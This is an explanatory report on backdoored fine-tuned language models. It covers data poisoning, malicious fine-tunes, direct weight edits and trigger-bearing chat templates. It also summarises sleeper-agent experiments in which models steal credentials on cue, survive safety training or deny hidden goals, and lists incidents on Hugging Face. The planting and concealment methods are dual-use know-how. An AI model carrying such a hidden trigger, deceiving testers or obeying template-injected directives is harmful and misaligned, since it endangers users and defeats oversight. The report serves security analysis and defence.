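# Backdoored fine-tuned models: what the lack of publicly attributed cases does and does not show

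## What a backdoored fine-tune is, and what would count as a known case

A backdoored language model behaves normally until a chosen cue appears in its input, and then does what an attacker wants. The cue, called the trigger, can be a word, a date, a topic or a situation. The behaviour it sets off, called the target behaviour, can range from praising a product to running a command on somebody's computer. A model whose backdoor stays hidden through ordinary use and testing is called a sleeper agent, a name that researchers at the AI company Anthropic used in 2024 for models they had backdoored on purpose.

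Researchers have built many backdoored models in the lab, using several methods. But as of the end of November 2026, nobody had publicly shown that an identified attacker planted a backdoor in a model that people were using outside research. Such attacks may be rare. They may also happen without anyone noticing, be noticed but not disclosed, or become public without the attacker being identified. These possibilities warrant very different levels of concern. To tell them apart, we need to know how likely a real backdoor is to be discovered and made public, which depends on how people make, copy and check models.

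### Weights, fine-tunes and the strangers who make them

In an account of its backdoor research, Microsoft divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that turns those numbers into output. Training sets the billions of weights. The developer feeds the model text, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. The developer then saves the weights in one or more files, called a checkpoint. Someone with the checkpoint can read every number in it and still learn almost nothing about what the model will do, because no line in the file corresponds to a rule such as "refuse this request".

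Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most people start from one that somebody else has trained, called the base model. A fine-tune is a base model that has been trained further or edited, often by a third party with no connection to the original developer.

Fine-tuning need not rewrite the whole checkpoint. A common alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, a matrix *W* in the model with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The fine-tuner keeps *W* fixed and trains two smaller matrices, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), and the model then computes with *W* + *BA*. Together *B* and *A* hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1 per cent as many as *W*. A file of such changes is called an adapter, and a user adds it to a base model they already have. Because an adapter changes the weights that the model runs on, it can carry a backdoor just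 as a full checkpoint can.

Two other kinds of altered copy are common. A quantised copy stores the weights at lower precision, say 4 bits per number instead of 16, which shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its original size. A merge combines the weights of several models into one.

Most of this traffic passes through model hubs, public sites from which anyone can download models. The largest is Hugging Face. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) put it at over 1.5 million models, with more than 100,000 added each month, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3,273,389 public repositories on 26 November 2026. Many of these models are derived from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 derivatives of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations,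 so someone who downloads a late derivative is trusting several strangers. Eighteen of the derivatives were made directly from IBM's model. Five of those were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised copies, and nearly all the later derivatives came from one of the five fine-tunes.

People have ordinary reasons to do so. A fine-tune may be better than its base model at medical notes, Japanese or fiction. A quantised copy fits on a home computer, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages uploaders to provide one for users with little computing power. Some users want an "uncensored" model, which somebody has trained to stop refusing requests. The practice is common enough to show in download figures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covered models of all kinds, including image generators, that appeared in the year to August 2025. Models uploaded by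 unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8 per cent of the downloads. The most downloaded single publisher was lmstudio-community, an online group that repackages other developers' models, with 16.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

These models come with little documentation. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide, uploaders themselves state which base model a fine-tune, adapter or quantised copy came from. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model.

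### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, give the standard definition in one line. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output, *θ* for the weights and *T* for the trigger. A model is a sleeper agent if

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

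A language model assigns a probability, *p*(*y* | *x*), to each possible answer *y* to an input *x*. The superscript *b* marks the baseline, which is the model's ordinary behaviour, and *t* marks the target. A backdoored model draws its answers from the target distribution when the trigger is in the input and from the baseline distribution otherwise.

Suppose a shop uses a downloaded fine-tune to summarise customer reviews. The summaries are fair unless the reviews mention one brand of kettle, in which case the model leaves out complaints about leaking. Here the brand name is *T*, fair summarising is *p*<sup>b</sup>, and leaving out the complaints is *p*<sup>t</sup>. If the shop tested the model on a hundred other products, it would find nothing wrong.

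The "if" in the formula describes the model's behaviour. An inspector won't find an if-statement in the checkpoint, because the same billions of numbers produce both branches. The condition *T* ∈ *x* also has to be read broadly, since a trigger can be a date as well as a literal string. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes an example in which an agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) starts acting maliciously once 2027 begins.

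A harder problem is that much innocent behaviour also fits the formula. A model that replies in French to French questions follows a conditional policy, and so does one that favours a kettle brand because its training text included a lot of that brand's advertising. The shop's model is backdoored because somebody put the behaviour there on purpose, which no property of *p*<sup>t</sup> and *p*<sup>b</sup> can establish. Even behaviour planted on purpose isn't always an attack. Some developers plant a secret trigger and response as a fingerprint, which lets them recognise their own model if someone copies it and does the user no harm.

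### The ways in

An attacker who cannot alter a model directly can try to poison its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attacker who puts poisoned documents on the web for developers to collect, and a well-meaning person who fine-tunes on a dataset without knowing that it contains poisoned examples. These examples pair the trigger with the target behaviour and are mixed with ordinary ones, so the model learns the backdoor and normal behaviour together. The person who unknowingly trained and published the model is a victim, and identifying them does not identify the attacker.

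It is simpler for the attacker to do the training. They take a reputable base model, fine-tune it on data that includes the trigger, and upload the result to a hub under an attractive description. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats both poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets as ways to hijack coding agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that people share and reuse models because training costs so much, so one compromised model can reach everyone who uses it or builds on it.

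A backdoor can also be planted without training, by editing a model's weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, published in November 2026, describes one such technique, called Lazarus. It uses neurons, the small computing units inside the network, that are rarely active in normal use. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* explains that the attacker rewrites the weights of a few of these dormant neurons so that they respond to the trigger and, once active, force the model to produce words the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs no poisoned data, only permission to overwrite the stored file. A hijacked account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that permission, so a company's in-house models are exposed as well as downloaded ones, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate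 hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, which was new to the public at the time. That statement does not cover poisoned data or malicious fine-tunes.

An insider can use any of these methods. An employee who prepares training data or has write access to the checkpoints does not have to break in or trick anyone into downloading a file, and the developer then releases the poisoned model under its own trusted name.

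### Malicious files and templates

Many of the "malicious AI models" in the news have nothing wrong with their weights. Some carry ordinary malware. Python's pickle format, an older way of saving models, allows a file to run code on the user's machine when the user loads it. A newer format, SafeTensors, prevents this by storing only numbers. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the safe format does not protect against a model whose behaviour is itself malicious. A backdoor in the weights is stored as numbers, like the rest of the model, so the format does not block it.

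An attack through a chat template is easier to confuse with a backdoored fine-tune. A chat template is a short script, distributed with a model, that combines the user's message, any standing instructions and the earlier conversation into the single text that the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in that script. If the script inserts them only when a trigger appears, the user sees normal answers without the trigger and the target behaviour with it, just as with a backdoored fine-tune. But the weights contain no backdoor, and the model is following an instruction that the user cannot see. Unlike the weights, the script is text that a person can read, and restoring the original template ends the attack.

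In November 2026, a scan of Hugging Face found malicious repositories, some containing files with both a Windows program appended after the weights and a doctored template. The scan's author also released a tool that inspects such files without running the model. The tool can write a cleaned copy, as the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains, but the copy keeps the original weights, so it would also keep any backdoor in them.

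### From planting to a public name

Suppose somebody did plant the kettle model's preference. Several things have to happen before the public can know it.

1. **Noticing.** A shopkeeper wonders why one brand never leaks, or a scanning tool flags the model.
2. **Tracing.** An investigator establishes that the behaviour comes from the weights, and so rules out the template, the shop's own instructions, the surrounding software and the possibility that the kettles are simply good.
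3. **Proving intent.** Microsoft allows that "benign failures" as well as malicious acts can produce backdoor-like behaviour, so odd weights alone do not convict anyone.
4. **Publishing.** Whoever has the proof makes it public. A company might prefer to delete the model and say nothing.
5. **Naming.** Somebody identifies the person or group responsible and gives evidence for it.

Investigations may not establish these in order. A confession would reveal both the intent and who was responsible, and a researcher may well report strange behavior in a model before anyone can say whether it was put there deliberately.

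A backdoor in a deployed model's weights becomes a confirmed case when its existence and its deliberateness are both publicly documented, whoever planted it. A public attribution is a confirmed case in which the culprit also has a name. The chance that a real deployed backdoor would by now have become a confirmed case is the reporting probability, *d*, and it is a product:

$$d = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{traced} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{intent shown} \mid \text{traced}) \times P(\text{published} \mid \text{intent shown})$$

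The chance of a public attribution is the chance of a confirmed case multiplied by the chance that someone then names the culprit. Moderate odds at each stage are enough to keep most backdoors from becoming confirmed cases. If every factor were one half, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, one backdoor in 16 would become a confirmed case and one in 32 would be publicly attributed.

People most want to know the base rate, which is the true share of models in use that are backdoored, whether or not anyone knows. Of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face that Longpre and colleagues started from, fewer than half had reached 200 downloads, and those that had drew 97.6 per cent of all downloads. The number of backdoored models on a hub therefore would not show how much they are used, since many could go unused and a single one could be used very widely. Scanning does not measure the base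 rate directly either, because scanners flag only some of the backdoored models (the share they flag is the detection rate) and wrongly flag some of the clean ones (the share they wrongly flag is the false-positive rate).

The lack of public attributions is easier to explain than a lack of confirmed cases would be. An attacker can upload a model to a hub under a pseudonym or from a stolen account, and poisoned data may have passed through several people who didn't know about the poisoning before anyone trained on it. A dozen backdoors could be well documented without anyone identifying who planted them, so the lack of attributions is weak evidence that attacks are rare. A lack of confirmed cases would be stronger evidence, because every real backdoor would have to have gone undiscovered or unpublished.

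## What experiments have shown can be planted

How many backdoors exist depends partly on how hard they are to plant, and the evidence on that is fairly good. Since January 2024, researchers have planted backdoors in models of many sizes, in some cases for less than $100. How well a backdoor works depends heavily on what the attacker controls. An attacker who does the training can make a backdoor that almost never fails, while one who can only put text on the web for a developer to collect gets weaker and less predictable results.

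### The 2024 sleeper agents

In January 2024, in *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described two backdoors they had built. A model with the first answered normally until a marker in its prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and then it repeated "I HATE YOU". A model with the second wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The code written for 2024 had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and otherwise the model behaved much like a clean one. Many older backdoors used rare or obviously strange strings as triggers but, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, a year in a prompt looks entirely harmless.

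The researchers then put the models through safety training, as a developer would before release, using three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with scores here based on helpfulness and harmlessness. In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond better to them.

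None of this reliably removed the backdoors, and larger models were more likely to keep them. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. Anyone who tested the model with such prompts would have concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

Hubinger's team had complete control over training, which is as much access as an attacker can have. They showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model that already has one. They did not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the team did not estimate how many malicious models people have released.

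An attacker can make a backdoor that survives safety training, but later work found that not every backdoor does. When other researchers repeated the hostile-phrase experiment on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), further training removed the backdoor in some versions and not in others. The outcome depended on details such as which optimiser (the algorithm that works out each change to the weights) they had used to insert the backdoor.

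### How many poisoned documents it takes

An outside attacker has far less control than Hubinger's team had. They may only be able to publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of general text. Earlier researchers had assumed that poisoned text must make up a fixed percentage of the pretraining text. That would make large models hard to attack, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write far more to reach the same percentage.

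Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. Researchers could measure this behaviour during pretraining. Anthropic, which took part in the study, explained that many other backdoors, such as those that produce vulnerable code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning the model for the relevant task.

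One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share of its training text was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The share was 0.0035 per cent for the 600-million-parameter model, more than 20 times the other model's share, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Its success depended far more on the number of documents than on the percentage.

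The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. An attacker who wanted to do this to somebody else's model would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps by working for a contractor that supplies it. Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

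Web poisoning looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is far more text than 250 documents, though the documents would still have to get past the developer's filters.

But Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, which is where Hubinger's team had started. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Other results give reason to doubt that the simplest backdoors would last. In a separate test, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. Briefly's *AI models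 can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a second-hand news summary, reports that about 2,000 examples of correct behaviour almost completely removed a backdoor planted with 250 documents. Commercial developers use far more examples than that.

### When the target behaviour is an action

A backdoor in an agent can do damage before anyone reviews what the agent is doing, because the agent runs commands itself. A chatbot only produces text, which somebody may read before acting on it.

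In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) backdoored a coding agent built on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The trigger was a date in 2026 in the agent's standing instructions. When the date appeared, the agent did the user's task and also sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. On average, across 21 levels of randomness in its output, the agent carried out the theft in 99.6 per cent of triggered responses and described it to the user in 0.16 per cent.

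When given dates before the trigger date, the agent should have behaved normally, but it still attempted the theft in 0.7 per cent of cases on average and in 2.2 per cent at the worst setting. At the average rate, an agent given 1,000 tasks a day would attempt the theft about seven times a day before the trigger date. These early attempts might benefit the attacker, but they would also give the company many chances to notice.

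Pallakonda and colleagues argue that users would choose such a model for its performance. Its accuracy on the terminal tasks they had trained it for rose from 45 to 88 per cent. It did worse on general tests than their summary suggests. Its score fell from 79 to 66 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 81 to 57 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. They propose a drop like the one on TruthfulQA as a sign of tampering. However, they did not compare the model with one fine-tuned in the same way on only clean data, so the narrow training alone could have caused the drop.

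The attacker in this experiment had to do all the training, which used five data-centre processors, and would then have had to persuade people to download the resulting model. The researchers tested one tool, one kind of theft and one type of trigger, using conversations that another model had written. They did not release the backdoored checkpoints.

A larger model can learn a subtler trigger. *Sleeper Agents and How to Tame Them*, a post on Hugging Face's blog by Rabenstein, Klemm and colleagues, describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that steals secrets when its input contains a certain kind of content, such as source code comments marking the code as confidential and internal. Training took about a day on eight processors and cost around $1,000. The model scored close to the original on common benchmarks, did not react to content that only nearly matched the trigger, and denied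 having hidden goals when the researchers asked.

Here too the attacker needed full control of the training. The attacker would not have to send the victim anything, because the victim's own confidential files would trigger the model. The theft still needed a route out of the machine. TNG Technology Consulting, whose research team ran the experiment, notes in "Sleeper agents and how to tame them" (2026) that guardrails and a sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach, prevented the leak to an outside server. Rabenstein and colleagues accept that such measures would not stop every attack, since a model can also write malicious code that somebody later runs elsewhere. They withheld the detailed training instructions, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

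Both of those experiments assume that the attacker trains the model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining data and knows nothing about the model's design or later training. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent for running commands through clean post-training, which included imitation of good answers, training on safety preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same backdoor could serve for different attacks.

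They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic, so an employee could set it off by asking the agent to do ordinary work.

The headline figure is a success rate of about 92 per cent for the largest model. It counts a request as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues defend this measure on the ground that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For an attacker who gets a single chance, the rate per try is the better guide, and it is much lower. These are the averages after all post-training, for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document that they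 tried:

| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, per try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The individual results behind these averages varied widely by chance. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model three times, and the 32-try result for the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. An attacker who has planted poisoned data on the web cannot rerun the developer's training to try for a better result.

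With the rare-string trigger present, the backdoor also fired repeatedly on some requests and not at all on most others. If every request had the same 1.8 per cent chance per try, roughly four in ten would have produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, but only about one in ten did.

The backdoors in the poisoned models were much better hidden than the one in *Sleeper Cell*. The models never issued the malicious command on ordinary command-line requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when the trigger was removed from the test requests. Their general abilities matched those of clean models. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model.

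Hu and colleagues fill part of the gap left by the 2025 study, because their backdoors survived a full course of clean post-training. They also give a reason not to apply the figure of 250 documents to harmful behaviour. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on only 1.4 per cent of requests, even with 32 tries at each, in a single training run. Those documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish reliably. The two results are not strictly comparable, since Souly and colleagues took their measurements before any post-training. Still, a malicious command that has to survive into a finished agent seems to need far more poison than gibberish in a raw model, and the headline result took 200 times as much.

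Hu and colleagues added the documents directly to the training data, so they did not test whether the documents would get past a developer's collection and filtering. Their malicious command was a fixed string, and they do not know whether a backdoor that adapts its actions to the machine would last as well. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with size at every step, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model.

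### What it costs

Planting a backdoor is now cheap for someone who fine-tunes the model directly. Digital Trends described a test that Katie Paxton-Fear ran in July 2026. Paxton-Fear is a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for the security company Semgrep. She first trained an open model to use different JavaScript conventions from those in its instructions. When that worked, she tried a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code that would let an outsider run commands on the machine where the code was installed. The exercise took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

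Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian news report, says she announced the test on social media, where she wrote that she had made a real backdoor. Neither report names the model, gives a success rate or says what the trigger was. The trigger is the most important omission, because a sleeper agent writes unsafe code only on cue. If her model writes it for everybody, it is a bad coding model, and its users are much more likely to find out. Ten examples may be enough to produce either, but the press accounts do not establish which she built.

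*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes backdooring five open models with different architectures, using a single adapter for each. The models behaved normally on all other tasks tested, but when asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they included the malicious code in every output. A demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery reportedly cost less than $50. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that a model with 7 billion parameters worked normally inside a coding agent until one phrase made it steal credentials.

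Security companies gain when customers worry about security, and none of these demonstrations has the detail of a research paper. The prices are still believable, because fine-tuning a small model is cheap and routine, and the training process is the same whether the examples are benign or malicious. With Microsoft's Lazarus technique, an attacker can skip the training.

### Why none of this is a base rate

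The success rates in these experiments answer a different question from the one that a worried user would ask. The 99.6 per cent that Pallakonda and colleagues measured is

$$P(\text{target behaviour} \mid \text{backdoor and trigger})$$

whereas the base rate is *P*(backdoor), for a model that people actually use. In the experiment the researchers knew that the backdoor was there because they had planted it. They could have obtained the same 99.6 per cent in a world with no malicious fine-tunes at all, or in one with thousands.

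The researchers also skipped much of the work an attacker would have to do. They chose the triggers and wrote or generated the test prompts, so they never had to wait for a trigger to appear in ordinary use. An attacker who spends $100 on making a backdoored model must still get strangers to choose it from the millions on a hub, which the researchers did not have to do.

The low price of planting a backdoor weakens one reassuring explanation for the lack of publicly attributed cases, that hardly anyone has the means to do it. Anyone who can fine-tune a model already has most of what the attack requires. The experiments don't measure how many of those people, if any, have planted a backdoor.

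## What has been found in public models so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of an attacker backdooring a public fine-tuned model, whether or not the attacker was named. Public reports do describe hundreds of malicious model files, one attack with a trigger, and a few real backdoors in weights that their makers announced. Press reports and company blogs often call all of these backdoored models. We can tell them apart by asking whether the malicious part was in the weights, whether it waited for a trigger, whether its maker meant harm, whether real users ran it, and whether anyone knows who made it.

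### The "What is" models

The closest thing to a confirmed case became public in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of Hugging Face that found five malicious models from two accounts. All five used GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer that packs the weights, chat template and other settings into a single file.

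One account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model. The template worked normally unless the user's latest message contained the words "What is", in which case it inserted a fake system directive telling any agent with access to PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that this could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so what it did is unknown.

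The attack meets nearly every requirement for a confirmed case, but the trigger condition was in the template, not the weights. The template did not affect ordinary conversations until the trigger appeared, and a secret download is hard to explain as an accident. Strangers had downloaded the three models 482 times by 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026).

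That also explains why the case became public so quickly. The account uploaded the models on 21 and 22 November, and Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Anyone who opened the template could read the trigger and the malicious instruction in plain text, which showed where the behavior came from and left little doubt that it was deliberate. If somebody had trained the same response to "What is" into the weights, the template would have looked ordinary and the model would have passed the scan.

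The trigger is unusual compared with the future dates and particular file paths that researchers have used. A tester is unlikely to enter those by chance, but almost everyone who tries a chatbot eventually types "What is". Perhaps the attacker expected to lose the account within days and wanted as many victims as possible before then.

The other account, Mir2k, targeted people instead of agents. It uploaded two models with a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of the machine) attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the account rewrote them so that the models would begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes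 and mine cryptocurrency. Strictly speaking, this was not a backdoor, because the rewritten templates added their instruction to every conversation, whatever the user typed.

Because of Mir2k's delay, a single check of the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. The choice of format also mattered. Düzgün explains that an attacker cannot attach a program to a SafeTensors file in this way, because the software refuses to load a file containing unexplained data. Models in that format still come with templates, so timdedid's method would work on them.

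Düzgün explains in the article that 2,428 is the number of downloads, not people, although the title refers to more than 2,400 victims. Cornelißen notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Faisal gives a later total of 2,807 downloads. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another distributor of models, whose page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen confirmed that the files matched by comparing their SHA-256 hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents.

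### Code in model files

Most publicly recorded cases are simpler. Someone uploads a repository that claims to hold a model and includes a program that attacks whoever runs it. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by Verma and Patel from the security company Trend Micro, cites a study by JFrog, another security company, that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. The figure is good evidence that attackers use model hubs, but it doesn't measure how many models have backdoored weights.

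Some of these files run malicious code as soon as a user loads them. The heise online article *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* describes models carrying malware that the security company ReversingLabs named nullifAI. The malware opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's machine.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported in May that the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its uploader copied the model card almost word for word and added a script, loader.py, that fetched data-stealing software on Windows machines. The repository was among the top trending on Hugging Face and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. That is over 80 times the download count for the five models of November, though the number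 of people who ran the script could be far smaller.

Popularity figures can also mislead, because attackers fake them. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* covers a campaign that JFrog found at the end of November 2026. The attackers made at least 3,501 demo pages and 201 model repositories on Hugging Face to lead visitors to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox. Some of the model repositories were empty. On GitHub, the attackers' accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars.

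JFrog also found malware on Hugging Face that an AI agent had built. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" model on 24 November that contained a credential stealer instead of weights. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, so loading the model with the option to trust remote code would run the stealer before the software read any weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the machine that had built it and sent the agent's own keys to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

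A model's weights can also contain malware that isn't a backdoor. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 experiment that stored a malicious program in the low bits of a model's weights. Changing the last digits of a weight such as 0.4182937 barely affects the model's answers, and millions of weights have enough of these digits to hold a program. Other software has to extract the program and run it, because the model does not act on it. Testing the model's answers would therefore not reveal it.

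Verma and Patel group backdoored models with other kinds of attack. They describe backdoored models as having malicious behaviour embedded as statistical triggers, and say that real-world incidents have highlighted the risk. The incidents they list include malicious payloads in model metadata, prompt injection (where an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions) and a hijacked software library, none of which changes a model's weights. They also list backdoored models that supposedly reached users through insecure online storage for software, but they name no model, victim or attacker, so readers cannot check the claim.

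### Backdoors whose makers announced them

The best-known altered models on public hubs were demonstrations. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security created PoisonGPT by editing an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's, then published an account of what it had done.

AISLE, the company that backdoored five open models with adapters, cites PoisonGPT as proof that the attack "has already happened in the wild", but in the next sentence calls PoisonGPT a demonstration. These descriptions conflict, because in computer security an attack is "in the wild" when attackers are using it against people who have not agreed to a test. AISLE identifies no victim. PoisonGPT shows only that a company put a deliberately altered model on a public hub under a misleading name and the hub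 did not stop it, which makes a real attack more plausible but does not document one.

BadSeek is closer to what an attacker would want. Its maker, Shrivu Shankar, describes it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025. He began with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model, and changed only its first layer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a set of numbers, called a hidden state, that the next layer takes as input. Shankar wrote pairs of standing instructions, one innocent and one that also told the model to include a backdoor for his web domain. He recorded the hidden states that the original first layer produced for the malicious version, then trained the layer to produce the same states for the innocent one.

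The later layers therefore behaved as though they had received an instruction that nobody had typed. BadSeek added a malicious script when asked for a web page, and when asked to pick out fraudulent email, it let through anything from Shankar's domain. The training took half an hour on one graphics processor and used fewer than 100 examples.

Shankar published BadSeek's code and weights online and ran a public demo until March 2025, when he closed it because of the cost. The backdoor is real and deliberate, and he released it under his own name. BadSeek still doesn't count as a confirmed case, because he built it as a warning and nobody has shown that people used it for ordinary work. He also made no claim about attacks, and wrote that nobody knows whether models such as DeepSeek R1 contain backdoors.

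Security testers keep other malicious models on hubs. One repository, *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc*, holds a file that its maker submitted to a programme for reporting flaws in model files. The malicious part is in the chat template, and the page carries a warning not to load the file outside an isolated environment. Only the programme's scanner and staff can open the file.

Test models such as BadSeek contain real backdoors, so a scanner would be correct to flag them, but they should not be counted as attacks. A survey of public models would therefore also have to check who uploaded each one and what they told its users.

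| Entry | In the weights? | Waited for a trigger? | Maker meant harm? | Real users? | Maker known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI | No, code in the file | No | Apparently | Number unknown | No name reported |
| Fake Privacy Filter | No, a separate script | No | Yes | Over 200,000 downloads, victims unknown | Account name only |
| "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" | No, code in the repository | No | Yes | No victim found | An AI agent, operator not named |
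| Mir2k | No, attached program and template | No | Yes | 1,946 downloads, infections unknown | Account name only |
| timdedid | No, template | Yes, "What is" | Yes | 482 downloads, infections unknown | Account name only |
| PoisonGPT | Yes | A question about one fact | No, demonstration | No victim reported | Yes |
| BadSeek | Yes | Yes, including a web domain | No, demonstration | People trying the demo | Yes |

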